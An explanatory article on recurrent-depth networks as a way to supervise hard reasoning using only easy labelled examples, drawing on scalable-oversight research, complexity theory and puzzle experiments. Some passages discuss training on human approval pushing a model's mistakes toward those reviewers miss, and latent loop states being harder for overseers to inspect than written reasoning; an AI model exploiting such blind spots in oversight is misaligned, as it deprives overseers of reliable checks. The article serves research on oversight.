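# Recurrent depth as a way to supervise hard reasoning with easy labelled examples

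## The supervision problem and the proposal to solve it by iteration

A recurrent-depth model is a neural network that applies the same block of layers to its internal state many times before it gives an answer. Whoever runs the model can increase the number of passes after training. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that small networks of this kind, trained on easy puzzles, could solve harder ones when they ran for longer. This matters for AI safety because people can mark a model's work reliably on easy problems but much less reliably on hard ones. A model that learned only from easy problems and solved hard ones with extra passes would extend human supervision to problems for which people can't supply answers.

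### Where good labels run out

A label is the correct answer attached to a training problem. Ratings do the same job where no single answer exists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for shaping chatbots, people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes the method as very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. It also gives an example where they could not: a future model might write a million lines of intricate code, and no human reader could say with confidence whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

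Labels contain errors well below that level. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates of up to 40% for PhD holders and PhD students on sufficiently specialised physics problems, all of which have objective answers. Labels for hard problems also cost more to collect, because few people can write them and each one takes longer.

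Label errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Burns and colleagues tested both kinds on science questions. A model trained on randomly flipped labels scored substantially above the labels' accuracy. When the errors followed a pattern that the model could reproduce, it learned the errors and hardly improved on its supervisor. Human mistakes on hard problems often follow a pattern too. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. They argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

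Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe two possible remedies. Scalable oversight improves the supervision signal, for example by breaking a hard task into parts that people can judge. Generalisation means training on tasks that people can supervise and relying on the result to carry over to the rest. (Hase and colleagues use "scalable oversight" for the whole problem.) The proposal to iterate for longer relies on generalisation. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can excel at harder tasks when humans supervise only easier ones. Easy-to-hard generalisation, in this sense, is success on problems harder than any labelled problem seen in training.

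In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Hase described a labeller who assigns probabilities to four possible answers, writing 1, 0, 0, 0 when sure and 0.25 for each when they have no idea. Sorting the questions by entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, separates those fit for training from the rest. This method requires labellers to know which questions they can answer. Burns and colleagues mainly study a different arrangement, in which a weak supervisor labels everything as best it can and gets many of the hard cases wrong.

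### A network that can run for longer

An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed depth. Each layer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and an input passes through the stack once. "What's 2+2" and a 30×30 maze then get exactly the same number of layers, as Ge and Liao (2026) point out in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*. A recurrent-depth model replaces the stack, or most of it, with a loop:

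z(t+1) = f(z(t), x), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

answer = g(z(T))

Here x is the problem in numerical form, f is the repeated block, and z(t) is the latent state after t iterations, meaning the vectors that f reads and rewrites. The readout g turns the final state into an answer. The block uses the same weights at every iteration (weight sharing), so T can be larger than any value used in training, whereas a network of twelve separate layers has no thirteenth layer to run. The training depth is the number of iterations used during training. For example, *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) trained at 16 iterations and tested at up to 128.

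Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, calls a network without the x inside the brackets autonomous: z(t+1) = f(z(t)). In that design the problem enters only through the starting state, and each iteration may overwrite part of it. Input recall includes x so that the block receives the original problem again at each pass. Ge and Liao describe a small Sudoku model that similarly linked each iteration back to the starting state and performed substantially worse when its designers removed the link.

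A small maze illustrates these parts. It has sixteen rooms joined by doors: the start, the exit, one room between them, and thirteen rooms in dead ends. The task is to mark the shortest route from start to exit. One known method fills in the dead ends by repeatedly closing every room that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the exit. Here x is the map, z(t) records which rooms are still open, and f is the closing rule. The rule needs the map at every iteration because the map shows where the doors are. If no dead end is more than two rooms deep, two iterations leave only the route. A third changes nothing because the state has reached a fixed point, meaning a state that f maps to itself. A recurrent-depth model has to learn this rule, or something that works as well, by training on solved mazes.

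Language models already have another way to use more computation on a hard question, which is to write out their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each piece of text becomes input for the next, so a longer text allows a longer sequence of computation. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) treats written reasoning and looping as two ways to achieve the same thing. Labovich lists three drawbacks of written reasoning: it scales poorly in time and energy, it forces every intermediate result into discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and the length of text used in training limits its depth. A loop can hold partial results that are awkward to put into words, such as all the digits still possible in each cell of a Sudoku. But an overseer can read a chain of thought and look for a bad step, whereas a loop's latent state is an array of numbers rather than text.

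### The proposal, step by step

1. Collect problems that people can label with confidence, and train f and g on them at a small training depth.
2. Freeze the weights.
3. Give the model a hard problem for which nobody has a label, and run f for more iterations than in training.
4. Read out the answer and use it.

Human labels are used only at the start, for training. Suppose a model is trained on sixteen-room mazes with short dead ends, at a training depth of four. It is then given a maze in which the thirteen rooms off the route form one long dead-end corridor. After four iterations of the closing rule, nine of those rooms are still open and the answer is wrong. After thirteen iterations, only the route remains open, although the dead ends in the labelled mazes were all much shorter.

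The proposal depends on that late improvement. Depth extrapolation means that accuracy on problems harder than those in training rises as iterations go beyond the training depth. A model might do well on the hard mazes at its usual four iterations and no better at thirteen. That would still be welcome easy-to-hard generalization, but the extra iterations would not have contributed to it.

### Three meanings of "harder"

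The corridor maze is harder because it takes more steps at the same input size. Extra iterations supply exactly what it lacks.

If the maze grows to 1,600 rooms but every dead end stays two rooms deep, two iterations of the closing rule are still enough. Success then depends on whether the learned rule works the same way with more rooms, which extra iterations do not ensure. Viakhirev and colleagues tested graph size and path length separately on one family of graph problems, where the task is to find which points a path can reach. Models that were competent at the trained sizes did not generalise at all to larger graphs. On graphs of unchanged size with longer paths, the models whose latent states settled towards a fixed point did generalise. The researchers therefore restrict their claims about extrapolation to tasks with a fixed input size. Many maze experiments cannot separate the two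 effects, because a bigger maze usually has longer routes too.

The last kind of difficulty is the need for an idea that the easy cases never required. Adding one door to the sixteen-room maze, from the far end of the long corridor back to the start, gives every room in the corridor two open neighbours, so the closing rule closes none of them. The state starts at a fixed point, so even after a thousand iterations the answer still wrongly includes a long detour along with the direct route. Finding the shortest route now requires comparing two routes, which is never necessary in a maze without loops.

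Something close to this happened in a real network. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examined a maze-solving model from the 2022 puzzle work whose training mazes contained no loops. The model's output agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 test mazes. Some of these mazes had loops, and on those the model failed in the same way dead-end filling does. Running it beyond 30 iterations on the mazes with loops did not help. The match is approximate, because the model also fails on some mazes that dead-end filling would solve.

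This is a problem for supervision by easy labels, because dead-end filling and a true search for the shortest route give the same answers on loop-free mazes. No number of correct labels on such mazes can show which method a network has learned. Knutson and colleagues connect their result to goal misgeneralization, in which a model's behaviour fits the intended goal during training but not elsewhere.

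Real problems mix these kinds of difficulty. Hase and colleagues list several things that make a question hard for people, including the need for specialised training, the time it takes, and disagreement between experts. Of the seven measures of hardness they use, the number of reasoning steps corresponds most directly to extra iterations. A college physics question may be hard because it depends on a law that no school question uses. That law may well have been in a language model's pretraining text, and in the interview Hase suggested that easy labels then mostly draw out a skill the model already has. A small network trained from scratch on only labelled puzzles has no earlier training that could have supplied the missing knowledge or skill.

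### Four conditions

The proposal needs all of the following:

1. The block has learned a repeatable procedure.
2. More iterations do no harm.
3. The hard problem needs more of the same steps.
4. Someone can tell when to stop and whether to trust the answer.

Training does not reliably teach a network a repeatable procedure. The network can fit its labels with a sequence of passes that works only at the training depth, or by matching familiar patterns. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some training runs on binary addition produced looped models that stayed accurate on numbers far longer than those in training, while other runs produced models whose accuracy collapsed soon after the training lengths. Runs still differed in this way when the experimenters fixed either the starting weights or the order of the data.

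Overthinking is the loss of a correct answer, or of accuracy, through further iterations. A model is depth-safe if further iterations do not make its answer worse. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) traces both the benefit and the harm of iteration to the learned update, which carries information farther but also determines where safe extrapolation ends. Depth-safety does not guarantee correctness because, as Viakhirev and colleagues note, a state can settle on a wrong answer. The maze with the extra door is an example.

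Whether a new problem needs only more of the same steps depends on the problem, and the people who pose it may not know because they have not solved it.

Published results can make stopping look easier than it is, because the experimenters know the correct answers. The addition study plots "oracle-over-iterations" accuracy, which credits a model with its best iteration, and Viakhirev and colleagues report accuracy at the best test-time depth alongside accuracy at the training depth. Someone with an unlabelled problem cannot choose the depth that way. They could wait until the answer stops changing, but Viakhirev and colleagues identify that point only after the run and say that their measure is not a halting rule. In some tasks, the state is not supposed to settle. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells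 that a fixed rule keeps updating, where the model has to stop after the right number of steps rather than at a fixed point.

Knowing when a model should stop iterating is separate from knowing whether to trust its answer. Anyone can check that a line through a maze runs from start to exit, however long the maze took to solve. Many of the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues can't be checked this way. They conclude that the generalisation route requires researchers to predict how a model will generalise, because nobody can measure its performance on the hard task directly.

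Viakhirev and colleagues propose four criteria, which overlap with these conditions. Accuracy must rise beyond the training depth. The answer must take longer to stabilise on harder problems, and be correct once it does. The correct answer must form gradually, and further iterations must not change it. Applying all four criteria requires known answers, so researchers can use them to qualify a model on a benchmark but not to confirm its answer to an unsolved problem.

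### Two literatures

The proposal combines research on recurrent networks with research on scalable oversight. Both fields use the phrase "easy-to-hard generalization", but they are concerned with different problems. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues started from the observation that a person who can solve small mazes can solve much larger ones with the same search techniques and more time. They wanted to know whether a network could learn a procedure that scales. Oversight researchers start from the shortage of trustworthy labels, and the main experiments of Sun, Hase and Burns and their respective colleagues vary the supervision of pretrained language models without adding iterations.

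No single author seems to have stated the whole idea, that reliable human labels are scarce and extra iterations can make up for the shortage. Labovich covers the part about iteration, writing that a looped model that has learned a stable algorithm may solve problems harder than any in its training by iterating more, though it remains unclear whether looped transformers achieve this. Hase and colleagues come close in a paper about scalable oversight, where they remark that recurrent computation at test time appears quite valuable for problems that need more reasoning steps than the training problems did, citing the 2021 and 2022 puzzle work. Burns and colleagues took their chess puzzles from a dataset that Schwarzschild's group had introduced and used them to fine-tune models from the GPT-4 family.

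## What theory says about running a trained loop for longer

Running a loop for longer adds sequential steps, so it can only help with problems that need many such steps. Complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations require, has identified some of these problems.

### What more depth can compute

A transformer processes all positions of its input at once, but its layers run one after another. Earlier proofs show that transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. Widely held conjectures imply that TC⁰ excludes graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. They also imply that it excludes some regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in one reading.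 Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is one such problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how much extra depth would be enough. They proved that a loop can solve both problems if its number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the input size. For connectivity, the construction starts from a table of which pairs of points have a direct link. In each iteration it looks, for every pair, for a third point that the table already joins to both. The table then covers chains of up to two links, then four, then eight, so ten iterations are enough for 1,024 points. (The closing rule for mazes, by contrast, removes one room of a corridor per iteration. How many iterations a problem needs depends on the procedure as well as the problem.)

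This construction uses 17 layers before the loop, two inside it and one after it. For 1,024 points, that makes 38 layers of computation, counting repeats of the loop. It also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than a billion at that size. The theorem is about the length of the computation, and the total work can still be very large.

Other ways of enlarging a transformer help less with these problems. A transformer of fixed depth remains within TC⁰ if its width grows only polynomially with the input length. The same is true if it uses a chain of thought whose length grows only logarithmically. A chain of thought adds one token per step, whereas each iteration of a loop updates every position at once. A longer chain of thought could still solve these problems, but it would need more sequential steps than a loop.

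The practical case for looping is weaker than the theorem may suggest. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 separate layers are enough in principle for connectivity on 128 points, and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. Logarithmic depth is also too little for some problems. If another standard conjecture is true, these include evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit and deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules, called Horn clauses, can all be true together. A loop would have to run for much longer on these problems.

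All these results concern what some setting of the weights could compute. Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training finds such settings, using ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers on a task like the five cups. Adding about 4.8 layers doubled the length of sequence the best model could handle, which fits the predicted logarithmic relationship. But they trained each depth separately, on sequences of up to 1,024 steps, and none of the models looped. The experiment therefore supports the theory about depth, but it doesn't test whether a model trained on short sequences can handle longer ones by looping more times.

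Training is much less dependable in that second setting, as the uneven runs on binary addition have already shown. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* trained models on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, the standard deviation between training runs was below 0.01 for ordinary transformers, which all failed in much the same way. For looped models it was 0.087 or 0.122, depending on how the number of iterations was set. Training with more iterations raised both average accuracy and the spread between runs on long numbers. The architecture could represent a procedure that extrapolates, but only some training runs produced one.

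### Fixed points and settling

What happens to a state that keeps passing through the same block is easiest to see with a single number. Take the update

z(t+1) = z(t)/2 + x

and start from z(0) = 0. For the input x = 3, the state goes 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on towards 6. The value 6 is a fixed point because 6/2 + 3 = 6. Each iteration halves the remaining distance, so the state settles. A different input leads to a different fixed point, 2x, which is what makes the loop useful: the place where it settles depends on the problem.

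A loop can have a fixed point and still not settle there. The update z(t+1) = 2z(t) − 6 also has its fixed point at 6, but from 5.9 the state moves to 5.8, 5.6, 5.2 and 4.4. Nearby states move closer to the fixed point if the absolute value of the update's slope is below 1, and away from it if that value is above 1. A real latent state has thousands of numbers, so the spectral radius replaces the slope. It is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how small changes to the state pass through one iteration. If the spectral radius is below 1, the fixed point attracts nearby states.

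### When an answer can no longer change

A state can keep changing slightly forever without affecting the answer. Suppose the readout in the example is "yes" when z is above 5 and "no" otherwise. The answer then changes from "no" to "yes" at the third iteration. Can we be sure it won't change back?

Viakhirev and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the answer never to change after iteration t, which is that the remaining path length R(t) is less than the decision margin μ(t). Here R(t) is the total distance the state will travel from iteration t onwards, and μ(t) is the largest distance around the current state within which the readout stays the same.

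This holds because the straight-line distance from z(t) to any later state is at most the length of the path between them, which is at most R(t). If R(t) is smaller than μ(t), every later state lies in the region where the readout gives the current answer.

In the example with x = 3, the numbers are:

| Iteration | State | Answer | Remaining path | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 6 | 5 |
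| 1 | 3 | no | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | no | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | yes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5.625 | yes | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 5.8125 | yes | 0.1875 | 0.8125 |

The answer takes its final value at iteration 3, but the condition that guarantees it first holds at iteration 4. This gap is longer when the state settles slowly. With the update z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + 0.6, which has the same fixed point, the answer becomes "yes" at iteration 18 and the guarantee begins at iteration 24. The guarantee also begins later when the margin is narrow. If the original update has to distinguish values above and below 5.99, the answer changes at iteration 10 and is guaranteed from iteration 11. Viakhirev and colleagues derive a general formula for steps that shrink geometrically, in which the freezing time increases with the size of the early steps and decreases when the margin is wider or the state settles faster.

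Checking that the answer stays the same can't replace measuring the path. Suppose the update is z(t+1) = z(t) − 0.1, starting from 10.05, and the answer is "yes" whenever z is positive. The answer is "yes" for a hundred iterations and becomes "no" at the next one. The remaining path here is infinite, and the second half of the proposition states that in such cases no finite run of identical answers guarantees the next. The answer can still change after a long run even if the steps shrink. If the state starts at 10 and falls by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, the steps approach zero, but their sum has no limit. The answer changes at step 12,367, when the state is moving by less than a ten-thousandth per iteration.

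Applying the condition to a trained network requires estimating an infinite sum from a finite run. Viakhirev and colleagues do this by measuring how quickly the steps shrink, so the guarantee holds only while the shrinking continues. Neither quantity in the condition requires a label, so the condition can be used on an unsolved problem, but it can't show whether the answer is right. If the right answer for x = 3 were "no", every number in the table would be the same, and the model would still settle on "yes" with a comfortable margin. In Viakhirev and colleagues' experiments, some of the models that settled most strongly solved none of the problems.

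### Making the fixed point depend on the problem

The state in the example settles on 2x because x enters at every iteration. Suppose instead that x sets only the starting state, so that z(0) = x and z(t+1) = z(t)/2 + 3. The state then approaches 6 whatever x is. After 20 iterations, changing x by 1 changes the state by less than a millionth.

Labovich proves that loops without input recall are generally limited in this way. For almost all settings of the weights, and under a technical assumption, their fixed points are isolated from one another, and there are finitely many of them if the states stay within bounds. The input can then do no more than select one from a predetermined set. For instance, z(t+1) = 1.5z(t) − 0.5z(t)³ carries every starting value between 0 and 1.7 to 1, and every value between −1.7 and 0 to −1. A long run preserves the sign of the input and nothing else. Training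 has trouble even with this selection, because the influence of the input on the final state shrinks exponentially, and with it the signal that would teach the network to use the input. (Labovich proves the technical assumption for a simple linear network and treats it as plausible for transformers.)

With recall, the fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes. In one dimension, a small change in the input moves an attracting fixed point by b/(1 − a) times that change, where a is the slope of the update with respect to the state and b is its slope with respect to the input. In the first example, a is 0.5 and b is 1, which gives the factor 2 in 2x. Labovich proves the corresponding formula for states with many dimensions.

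Recall makes useful fixed points possible, but training still has to find weights for which the loop converges to them. Without further stabilization, the range of suitable weights can be narrow. In one common design that lacked it, no model achieved any accuracy on hard problems once the spectral radius of the matrix carrying the old state into the next iteration exceeded 1.1. High learning rates tended to increase this radius. Labovich's remedy is outer normalization, which rescales the state at the end of each iteration. In one Sudoku model with outer normalization, the spectral radius of the whole loop averaged 0.89 at its fixed points, and removing the normalization at the same states raised the average to 3.96.

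To test the predictions, Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers with at most 30 iterations, then ran them for 500. The training sets contained chess puzzles rated below 1600, Sudoku puzzles that a standard solver finishes with little backtracking, and prefix sums of 32 binary digits. A prefix sum here records, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The hard tests contained chess puzzles rated 1600 to 2000, Sudokus from the fifth of the dataset that needs the most backtracking, and prefix sums of 512 digits. The table gives the percentage of hard problems solved completely by the best configuration of each type, averaged over ten training runs.

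| Model | Chess | Sudoku | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without recall | 17.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Loop with recall, no outer normalization | 36.8 | 21.3 | 95.6 |
| Loop with recall and outer normalization | 41.3 | 34.7 | 99.9 |
| Fifteen separate layers | 40.5 | 0.2 | not compared |

The three loops rank in the predicted order on every task. The effect of recall is clearest on prefix sums, where the best loop without it solved 95% of the 32-digit problems and none of the 512-digit ones. Labovich attributes this to the longer input, which enlarges the state and so changes the set of fixed points, leaving few that can be selected in the way learned during training.

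Other results support the proposal less. On chess, fifteen separate layers did about as well as the best loop. On Sudoku, the best type of loop still failed on almost two thirds of the hard puzzles. Labovich checked a model of that type for convergence, and it reached a fixed point on only two of five puzzles. The table also compares different architectures at 500 iterations, not the same model at 30 and at 500, so it shows which designs still work after a long run but not how much the extra iterations contributed.

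Labovich describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They are also local, meaning that a fixed point may attract nearby states even though the loop starts too far away to reach it. They apply only to tasks whose answer is a resting state, which excludes the cellular automaton discussed earlier. But a technique designed to produce fixed points was useful even on that task. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* reports that a model using it extrapolated to depth 60 in every training run.

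### How far a trained loop can go

None of these results shows how much harder a problem a trained loop can solve. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* proves such a result for one task, deciding which pairs of points in a graph are connected. The researchers train the model with K iterations, then freeze its weights and run it for longer.

The starting state is a matrix P, in which each row spreads one unit of weight over a point and its neighbours. Multiplying P by itself spreads the weight further, but never from one connected group of points to another. If the spreading continued forever, each point's weight would end up evenly distributed over its group, which is the target in training. The block can cube its matrix in one iteration, so t iterations amount to 3^t rounds of spreading. A fixed threshold on the entries then turns the matrix into answers.

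After training, the state has the form

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

where E is the matrix that spreads every point's weight evenly over the whole graph, and γ is a single number that training determines. With γ = 1, the block would compute pure spreading and could run for ever. But at K iterations the spreading is unfinished, and the model can reduce its training error slightly by mixing in some of E. So training settles on a γ just below 1. This small compromise compounds, because each further iteration roughly cubes the factor in front of the graph's own information. Eventually E dominates, and the readout declares every pair connected.

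The paper demonstrates this with a block trained for three iterations on eight separate paths of four points. On two separate paths of sixteen points, the block labels every pair correctly after six iterations. With too few iterations it misses real connections, and with too many it adds false ones. For a fully trained block, the factor in this example works out at 0.9998 after three iterations, 0.61 after ten and 0.22 after eleven. The paper's formulas guarantee correct answers from six to ten iterations, and at eleven the two paths merge. An overseer who saw the same answer at every iteration from six to ten would have no warning that it would change at eleven.

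This block has no input recall, since the graph enters only as the starting state. In the long run it settles on the same stable state for every graph, as Labovich's analysis suggests it would. That state is wrong for any graph with more than one group.

The guarantee can still cover graphs much larger than those in training. The paper defines a graph's hardness as roughly the number of iterations that weight needs to spread across its largest group. Let H be the greatest hardness in training. For large H, and under a regularity condition on the training graphs, there is a single test depth T at which the block solves every graph with hardness below T. T exceeds the training depth K by an amount proportional to H × 3^(K − H), so each additional training iteration roughly triples the gain. Each iteration also triples the rounds of spreading, so a small increase in depth lets the block solve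 much larger graphs. In the limit of large s, a model trained on paths of s points, with K about equal to H, can solve paths of nearly s² points. Increasing K by one raises this to nearly s⁴ points.

The researchers can calculate T from the training problems alone, so in this setting they can decide when to stop without any hard labels. However, a few unexpectedly hard training graphs reduce the gain. If a fraction ε of them exceeds hardness H, a related theorem limits the guaranteed gain to the order of log(1/ε), however large K is.

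Training with a larger K can also fail. From one starting point, models trained with up to four iterations reached the optimum, while those trained with six or eight stayed near their initial error. Starting with γ closer to 1 fixed this, but such a model is close to pure spreading before training.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The block uses a simplified, linear form of attention and lacks several standard parts of a transformer. Training uses unlimited correctly labelled graphs, the names of the points carry no information, and the weights start in a symmetric pattern. The test graphs have the same total number of points as the training graphs. The researchers leave open whether other tasks behave similarly. Still, the proof shows that training on easy cases can produce a loop that solves harder ones when run for longer, as the proposal requires.

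### Why easy labels leave the hard answer open

That proof depends heavily on its symmetry assumptions, which reduce the possible results of training to a single number, γ. A small example shows that labels alone could not have excluded so many alternatives.

The task is to decide whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. Two update rules each read one digit per iteration, keep a counter c that starts at 0, and leave the state unchanged after the last digit. Both answer "odd" if c is odd.

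- Rule A: add the digit to c, and go back to 0 on reaching 2.
- Rule B: add the digit to c, and go back to 0 on reaching 9.

Suppose people correctly label all 510 strings of up to eight digits. No such string has more than eight 1s, so rule B's counter never goes back to 0 and holds the number of 1s. Both rules therefore answer all 510 correctly. They also agree after every iteration, so labels for the intermediate answers would not distinguish the rules.

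On a string of nine 1s, Rule A finishes with c = 1 and correctly answers "odd". Rule B's counter climbs to 8 and returns to 0, so it answers "even", and it is wrong on every string with nine to seventeen 1s. The rules' dynamics don't reveal this error, because both rules read the input at every iteration and both reach a fixed point when the digits run out, after which overthinking cannot change either answer.

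One label for the string of nine 1s would rule out rule B. But a rule that returns to 0 on reaching 11 would still fit, and however long the labelled strings are allowed to be, a rule that returns to 0 at some larger odd number will fit all of them. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) states the general condition. A learner can be certain of generalising perfectly from examples of some finite length only if, for each function it might have to learn, examples up to some length rule out every other candidate. Parity does not meet this condition when the candidates include counters of every size.

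Restricting the candidate rules can help. If the counter could take at most ten values, correct labels for strings of up to nine digits would eliminate every wrong rule of this form. For richer classes of rules, though, limiting complexity may not give a usable limit on the length of examples needed. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* showed that no computable formula gives a sufficient length from the size of a linear context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for generating nested patterns. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) extends this result from length to any computable way of ordering all examples from easy to hard, when no algorithm can decide in general whether two descriptions define the same function.

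These theorems are about certainty, and training does not pick at random among the rules that fit. It might favour rule A, whose counter needs two values, over rule B, whose counter needs nine. But a preference for simple rules can also favour the wrong one. On mazes without loops, filling in dead ends is arguably simpler than comparing routes, and the maze network that Knutson and colleagues examined behaved much as if it had learned to fill in dead ends. Confidence in a hard answer must come from something other than the easy labels, such as knowledge of which rules training favours or an independent check of the answer.

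## Puzzle experiments in which longer iteration solved harder problems

Theory does not predict which procedure a network will learn from easy labels, so researchers have to train networks and test them on harder problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* with prefix sums, mazes and chess puzzles.

### The 2021 experiments

| Task | Labelled training problems | Harder test problems |
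|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 10,000 strings of 32 binary digits | Strings of 40 and 44 digits |
| Mazes | 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 | 10,000 mazes of size 13×13 |
| Chess | 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 | 100,000 puzzles rated above 1,385 |

Each label was a complete answer: every digit of the prefix sum, the whole route through the maze, or the squares where the best chess move starts and ends. An answer counted as wrong if any digit or pixel was wrong.

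The networks were convolutional. Each layer computes a position's new value from that position and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights at every position, so the network can accept a string or maze of any size. One layer processed the input, a block of four layers repeated, and three more layers produced the answer, so ten iterations gave a depth of 44 layers. The researchers compared these looped networks with feed-forward networks that had the same layout but separate weights in every block.

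At equal depth, recurrent networks did only slightly better than feed-forward networks, solving 25% to 35% of 40-digit strings with 9 to 11 iterations, compared with 22% to 25%. With extra iterations, the recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the harder strings. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53% of 40-digit strings and 27% of 44-digit strings. Recurrent networks trained on mazes at depth 20 solved about half of the larger mazes at that depth and more than 70% after five more iterations. All three tasks showed depth extrapolation, but the gains on chess were modest.

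The researchers found that the network's confidence was a good guide to correctness on all three tasks, so they took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident. Because this rule requires no labels, it would also work on a puzzle nobody had solved.

### One prefix sum, four digits at a time

The researchers plotted a network's confidence in every digit after each iteration to see what the extra iterations did. The network was trained on 32-digit strings at a depth of ten. On a 40-digit string, the early digits settled first, and the last ones settled only at the eleventh iteration.

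A shorter string shows how this could work. The first digit of the answer copies the first digit of the input. After that, each answer digit repeats the one before it if the input digit is 0, and switches if the input digit is 1. A layer passes information along by one position, so a block of four layers can settle four more digits per iteration:

| | Digits 1–4 | Digits 5–8 | Digits 9–12 | Digits 13–16 |
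|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1001 | 0101 | 0110 | 1101 |
| After iteration 1 | 1110 | ???? | ???? | ???? |
| After iteration 2 | 1110 | 0110 | ???? | ???? |
| After iteration 3 | 1110 | 0110 | 0100 | ???? |
| After iteration 4 | 1110 | 0110 | 0100 | 1001 |

In iteration 2, for instance, the last settled digit is 0 and the next inputs are 0, 1, 0, 1, so the answer stays at 0, switches to 1, stays at 1 and switches to 0.

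If people had labelled only eight-digit strings, a training depth of two would have been enough. At that depth, half of this answer is still missing, and two more passes of the same rule complete it. (A real network becomes gradually more certain of a digit instead of filling in a blank, but 40 digits in eleven iterations is close to the same pace.)

The rule doesn't use input digits 13 to 16 until iteration 4. If the input enters only through the starting state, the state has to preserve those digits through three updates first. At this pace, it would have to preserve the last digits of a 512-digit string through more than 120 updates.

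### Overthinking and two remedies

The 2021 paper already included a case in which further iteration spoiled a correct answer. One maze network, with a training depth of six, found the correct route at iteration 7, kept it at iteration 8, then changed a few pixels at iteration 9.

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by largely the same group, showed that this was a general problem. Networks of the 2021 type solved 95% of 48-digit strings after 42 iterations and 86% of 13×13 mazes after 40, but their accuracy fell sharply with further iterations, which the researchers called overthinking. These networks solved none of the much larger problems, which need hundreds of iterations.

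The first remedy was input recall, with an extra layer to merge the original problem into the latent state.

The second remedy changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Normally the network runs for a fixed number of iterations, m, and the loss depends on the answer at the end. The network can then learn steps that work only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth. The progressive loss discourages this. For each batch of easy problems, training goes as follows:

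1. Pick a random n from 0 to m − 1, and a random k from 1 to m − n.
2. Run n iterations and treat the result as a new starting state. Training does not trace errors back through these iterations.
3. Run k more iterations and compare the answer with the labels. The error is the progressive loss.
4. Separately, run all m iterations from the beginning. The error here is the ordinary loss.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × progressive loss.

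The main experiments used m = 30. If n is 12 and k is 7, the block has to get from its state after 12 iterations to the right answer in 7 more. The next batch might use n = 3 and k = 20, so counting iterations doesn't help. The best α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes. When the researchers fixed n at 0 instead of choosing it randomly, accuracy on 512-digit strings fell from 97% to 90%.

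The table gives the peak percentage accuracy of each type of network on the harder problems. The training problems were again 32-digit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles.

| Network | 512-digit strings | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with neither change | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Loop with progressive loss only | 11.3 | 0.0 | 82.3 |
| Loop with recall only | 96.2 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
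| Loop with both | 97.1 | 97.3 | 82.7 |
| Feed-forward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |

On strings, recall accounted for nearly all of the improvement, although the progressive loss roughly halved the number of iterations needed to reach the peak, from 466 to 237. On mazes, recall was essential and the progressive loss added 15 points. The researchers also ran the network for 2,000 iterations on a hundred 201×201 mazes. It solved 74 perfectly and got a single pixel wrong in 20 others. It also solved an 801×801 maze.

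The feed-forward networks' score of zero on 512-digit strings is weaker evidence than it looks. A network about 124 layers deep, with each layer reaching one position further, cannot carry information from one end of the string to the other, whatever it has learned. Labovich left a fixed-depth network out of the same comparison for a similar reason. The 2021 comparison on 40 and 44 digits was fairer because 68 layers can span the whole string.

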